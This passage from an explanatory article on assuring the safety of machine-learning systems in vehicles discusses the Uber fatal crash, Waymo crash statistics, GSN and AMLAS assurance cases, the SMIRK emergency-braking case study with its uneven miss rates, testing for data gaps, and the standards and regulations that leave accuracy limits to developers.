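| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the next lane and not moving |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
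| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it did not use the record of Herzberg's steady movement across the road. It also treated objects classified as "other" as stationary, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

By the time the software predicted a collision, the car was about 23 metres away and travelling at 43 miles per hour. Braking to a stop at 7 m/s² would have taken about 27 metres. The software then waited one second before any braking, a delay Uber had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms.

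A per-image test would not have revealed this fault. The system did well at detecting whether an object was present. Its labels were often wrong, but label accuracy doesn't depend on the order of the errors. Suppose a system labels an object "bicycle" in six of 12 images and "other" in the rest. If all the "other" labels come first, it loses the object's history once. If the labels alternate, it loses the history 11 times and can never measure the object's speed. Accuracy is 50% in both cases. A useful test would follow each object through a whole approach and measure how early the system predicts a collision.

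The safeguards failed as well. Uber's software had no emergency braking of its own, and the Volvo's built-in braking system was switched off while Uber's software controlled the car. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on, and the car avoided the pedestrian in 17. Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat, who was looking at a phone. The board named that inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as contributing factors.

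### Crash rates of robotaxis

The most direct test of a whole driving system is its record on public roads. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published the largest body of such evidence. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers driving without a person at the wheel up to January 2025. It compares the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same cities, adjusting for where the cars drove and for minor crashes not reported to the police.

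Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. In the company's updated figures, which cover 127 million miles through September 2025, the reduction in serious-injury crashes was still around 90%. Neither chance nor small faults in the comparison could explain differences this large.

Insurance claims give a similar result. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024) compared claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those against human drivers, using data from the insurer Swiss Re, in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Liability claims depend less on how police record crashes, but they leave out many crashes for which Waymo was not responsible.

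Waymo employees wrote or co-wrote both studies, although the company publishes crash data that outsiders can check. The comparison group also includes drunk and tired drivers and older cars, so comparing Waymo with it can show that Waymo is safer than average traffic, but not that it is safer than a sober driver in a new car. The insurance study partly addresses this with a second comparison, against recent car models, and Waymo still did much better.

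At the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles and 1.4 in 127 million, far too few to compare death rates. (The rate on city streets may differ from the national average, which includes highways.) Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, a prominent critic of the industry's safety claims, has long made this point. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which he wrote with William Widen, also argues that a good average is not enough if a car drives negligently in particular situations or shifts risk onto vulnerable people.

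The school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 times in the 2025 school year that Waymo cars illegally passed a school bus that had stopped for children. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025. None of the cars had hit a child, so the fault did not appear in the injury statistics.

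## Building and judging the assurance case

A regulator has to weigh Waymo's low injury rate together with its cars' illegal passes of school buses, because both are evidence about the same system. An assurance case sets out the reasoning for such a decision by dividing a safety claim into smaller claims and linking each to evidence. An accuracy figure may be one piece of evidence among dozens, and the case has to show which claim it supports.

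### Claims, evidence and stated doubts

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in goal structuring notation (GSN), which has a standard shape for each kind of statement. The detector of No Entry signs could supply these examples:

| Element | What it contains | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | A claim | The system fails to confirm at most one No Entry sign in 5,000 |
| Context | The conditions in which the claim applies | Listed airports, taxiing at up to 30 knots |
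| Strategy | How the goal divides into smaller goals | Argue separately about the camera, the network and the cockpit display |
| Assumption | Something the argument takes as true | Pilots react within three seconds |
| Justification | Why a choice is reasonable | A missing alert is a minor failure because the pilots are also looking out |
| Solution | Evidence | 14,978 approaches without a missed sign |

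A small diamond marks a goal that nobody has supported yet. Since 2021 the notation has also included a way to challenge any part of the argument. A reviewer might write "none of the test signs was faded" next to the figure of 14,978 approaches. The team would then have to test on faded signs or exclude airports that have them.

An argument can be unsound even when it is laid out as a tree. The 14,978 approaches support the goal only if they were independent and typical of actual use, and each condition needs its own evidence. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) also stresses that a safety argument remains valid only while its context and assumptions hold.

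### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) provides ready-made GSN arguments for a machine-learning component and a process for producing the evidence. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published the first version at the University of York as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Paterson and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with a car that has to recognise stop signs.

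| Stage | What it produces | Where accuracy enters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, based on the vehicle's hazards | The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres |
| 2. Requirements | Limits on the model's performance and robustness | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in the expected rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | Separate data for development, internal testing and verification | The data determine what any later score measures |
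| 4. Learning | A trained model and a log of design decisions | Internal test scores help to choose between candidate models |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that played no part in development, and any formal proofs | The model has to meet the limits from stage 2 |
| 6. Deployment | Integration tests and a plan for monitoring | The team measures performance again on the vehicle's hardware |

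In the first stage, engineers derive the 95% figure from an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, much as Pai derived a miss rate for No Entry signs. Paterson and colleagues do not give the numbers behind the 95%. They allow a false stop sign in just under 1% of frames, which could mean nearly six false stop signs a minute at ten frames a second.

The second stage is the weakest part of the example. Suppose a detector finds the stop sign in 92% of frames, never raises a false alarm, and misses the sign in the other 8% at every threshold. Its average precision is 0.92, so it passes the limit of 0.90, but the safety requirement allows it to miss the sign in only 5% of frames. Paterson and colleagues require developers to show that the chosen limit satisfies the original safety requirements, which no developer could do for this limit.

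In the fifth stage, testers deliberately collect difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog at dusk. The team therefore has to reweight the results before using them to estimate the failure rate in normal use.

The last stage can uncover hazards that accuracy does not measure. During clinical use of an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer, the team discovered that the system could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the diseased tissue on the map it showed to doctors. The team had to reopen its original hazard analysis.

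*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that the safety requirements in AMLAS are always based on the model's performance and robustness. But Paterson and colleagues list how to define precise metrics for those requirements among the method's open questions. A developer who follows AMLAS will know where an accuracy limit belongs in the argument, but has to find the right limit by other means.

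### A worked case: SMIRK

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete AMLAS case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator. They also published its code and data. When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A monitor called a safety cage then rejects detections that look unlike the training data. If the safety cage accepts the detection, the car brakes at full power.

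The operating domain is deliberately narrow. It covers single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards: failing to detect a pedestrian and braking for something that is not a pedestrian. They took the 93% accuracy requirement from an example in the AMLAS guidance and adapted most of the other requirements from earlier work by Gauerhof et al., who describe model performance as just one aspect of safety. Borg and colleagues report checking the 93% figure in simulation, but they do not derive it from an acceptable number of collisions.

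Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 new images. The main results were:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

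(The first two rows divide by all images, including those without a pedestrian. Even a perfect detector would therefore have scored only 96.3% in the first row.)

Borg and colleagues conclude that the system with the cage meets every requirement. However, the last requirement is that 99% of runs contain no more than one miss, and they tested it by allowing 3% of runs to exceed that limit instead of 1%. Neither version meets all the requirements as written. The detector alone makes too many false detections, and the version with the cage misses a pedestrian more than once in too many runs.

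The cage also raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Only three simulated people appear in the verification images, and the published results by sex and age show who was affected:

| Simulated person | Misses without the cage | Misses with the cage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

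These figures cover all distances. Most misses of the child were at more than 80 metres, outside the range the requirements cover, but nearly all misses of the worker were within 50 metres. Each person acted out the same 616 scenarios, so about 29,000 of the images taken within 50 metres should show the worker. The miss rate for the worker at that distance is therefore about 9%, above the 7% limit for pedestrians as a whole.

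Borg and colleagues looked closely at children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, and showed that the system met the limits for them. They did not do the same for the worker, who appears in their results as "males". The three people in the development data wore casual or business clothes, so the cage probably rejected the worker because he looked unfamiliar. Once the cage rejects an object, that object stays rejected, so one bad image could prevent the car from braking for him at all.

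The team also tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. The car braked in all 25, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. Even if the 25 had been a random sample, they would rule out only a failure-to-brake rate above 11%.

One of the two collisions needs more explanation than it received. The car was travelling at 16.00 metres per second when a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards it, and it hit the pedestrian at 15.99 metres per second. Braking as hard as in the other collision would have slowed it to roughly 11 metres per second. The log shows no delay in braking, but it measures delay only from when the radar reports a likely collision, so it would not reveal a late radar report.

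Other gaps follow from the simulator. The tests for false braking used plain shapes such as cones and cubes, and every pedestrian had the same radar signature. Borg and colleagues acknowledge these limits and warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. They also largely removed the record of which partner did what, because the companies feared liability. An assessor would need to know who was responsible for each part in a case for a real car.

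### Looking for gaps in the test data

SMIRK's construction worker was in the test data, but a condition that is missing altogether cannot show up in any score. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, propose a process for finding such omissions. The developer measures what a test set lacks, adds images to fill the gap and checks whether the model does worse on them. The developer then repeats this with a different measure of data quality. They tried it on two systems:

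| | Stop-sign recognition | Railway-track segmentation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Recognise stop signs among other traffic signs | Label the pixels in a train's view that show track |
| Metric | Miss rate (lower is better) | Average overlap between predicted and labelled areas (higher is better) |
| Original result | 3.33% | 57.68% |
| Missing condition | Snow | Fog |
| Result with that condition added | 32.6% | 43.87% |

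The stop-sign result is easier to use in a safety argument because a missed stop sign is close to the hazard. The railway metric averages overlap across classes, and the data set's labels also include sky and vegetation, so a 14-point drop could mean that the model missed the rails or that it drew the edge of the trees badly. An assessor would need the result for the rails alone.

The railway data also show how a coverage figure can mislead. The test images contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels (99.7%), but no image showed fog, because fog was not on the list of labels.

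Software added the snow and fog to existing images, and Sahu and Carlan leave open whether such images can replace real ones. A runtime monitor reduced the miss rate in snow to 7.9% on the images it accepted, but without knowing what share it rejected, nobody can tell whether a car could drive with it. Sahu and Carlan set no limits in advance for either system. The results are good grounds for challenging a claim that the test data are complete, but they do not show what miss rate would be acceptable.

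### What the rules ask for

The main standards and laws for vehicles, aircraft and medical devices also leave that limit to the developer. None of those described here sets a general minimum accuracy, but most call for the developer to justify the metric and its value.

For cars, ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed, such as a network that fails to recognise a pedestrian. The standard requires a quantitative acceptance criterion for each safety goal and validation targets for arguing that the system meets it, as Burton (2022) explains in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*. Burton argues that a measured failure rate will usually not be enough, because nobody knows the operational profile exactly. The assurance case also needs evidence about the model's particular weaknesses and the safeguards that catch its errors.

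ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance specific to AI in road vehicles. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the AI system and support them with an assurance argument, but they choose the metrics and limits. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, makes the safety case its central requirement. It lists many topics that the case has to address and calls for independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for safety.

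In aviation, EASA's 2024 concept paper and the 2025 draft of the SAE and EUROCAE standard both rely on performance requirements, but neither sets one figure for all systems. The concept paper is non-binding guidance, though EASA began consulting on formal rules in November 2025.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices report performance with confidence intervals and for relevant patient groups. Under separate guidance finalised in December 2024, manufacturers can have planned model updates approved in advance, with acceptance criteria for each. FDA guidance is not binding, and the performance a device needs depends on what it is for.

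Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but sets no number. The developer must declare the level and the metric in the instructions for use. In the version adopted in 2024, the article applies to many medical devices but not directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. The original deadlines were August 2026 for high-risk systems and August 2027 for those in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these deadlines to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

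This flexibility is reasonable, since missed stop signs and missed tumours need different limits. But it also means a certificate of compliance does not show whether the limit was a good one. A developer could cite a published example, as SMIRK's team did for its 93%, and an assessor should then ask how the developer derived the limit from the hazard.

### How far to trust an assurance case

The most serious objection to assurance cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this argument in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and recommended that analysts instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

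The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, after engineers had completed the case, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had left about 40% of the identified hazards unresolved, and the independent adviser had supported the case without reading the reports behind it.

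AMLAS includes some protection against this bias. It requires verification to be independent of development, and testers are supposed to look for inputs that make the model fail. But Nimrod shows that formal independence is not enough. The reviewer also needs the data, the time to study them and the authority to stop the project.

Another remedy is to make counter-arguments part of the case. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose that developers search for "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false, and record how they resolved each one. For SMIRK, a reviewer could have challenged the claim that the system misses at most 7% of nearby pedestrians by suggesting that most of the misses might involve one kind of person. Anyone can check this in a few minutes with the published tables, which is a strong argument for publishing the whole case. If those were people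 in work clothes, the team could add them to the training data or exclude them from the operating domain, though it would be hard to guarantee that a country road has no road workers.

There is little direct evidence that assurance cases prevent accidents. Paterson and colleagues describe the use of assurance cases in aerospace, rail, defence and nuclear power as a success, but widespread use does not show that they reduce accidents. Industries that require safety cases also tend to have inspectors and incident reporting, so it is hard to tell what the cases contribute. The published applications of AMLAS, which include sepsis treatment, wildfire alerts and SMIRK, show that teams can follow the method, but not that the resulting systems are safer. A useful experiment would be to plant known faults in several assurance cases and count how many the reviewers find.

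It is also hard to judge how much confidence a finished case deserves. Suppose a claim depends on 20 smaller claims, and an assessor is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the same flaw would make all of them false, the chance is 95%. If no two could be false together, it is zero. The assessor seldom knows which of these assumptions is closest to the truth.

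Zhao and colleagues avoid some of this by building the case around one number, the probability of failure per demand. They use evidence from development to set the starting confidence for conservative Bayesian inference, and organise that evidence by dividing the network's error into three parts: ambiguity in the correct labels, the limits of the chosen architecture, and how far the trained network falls short of the best one possible with that architecture. The difficult step is turning evidence about these parts into a figure such as 90% confidence. A careful review of the training data should make an assessor more confident, but there is no accepted rule for how much.

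Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance try to quantify confidence in the safety argument for their parking system, which the system's earlier safety case did not do. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, to combine doubts about the data, the model and the testing with the current driving conditions. The result depends on the probabilities that engineers enter.

In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods for calculating confidence. They showed that the methods can give implausible results, and found little evidence that any would be trustworthy in practice. A calculated confidence of 95% is therefore a poor reason to approve a system. An assessor can still use the calculation to see which doubt affects the result most, and ask for more testing there.
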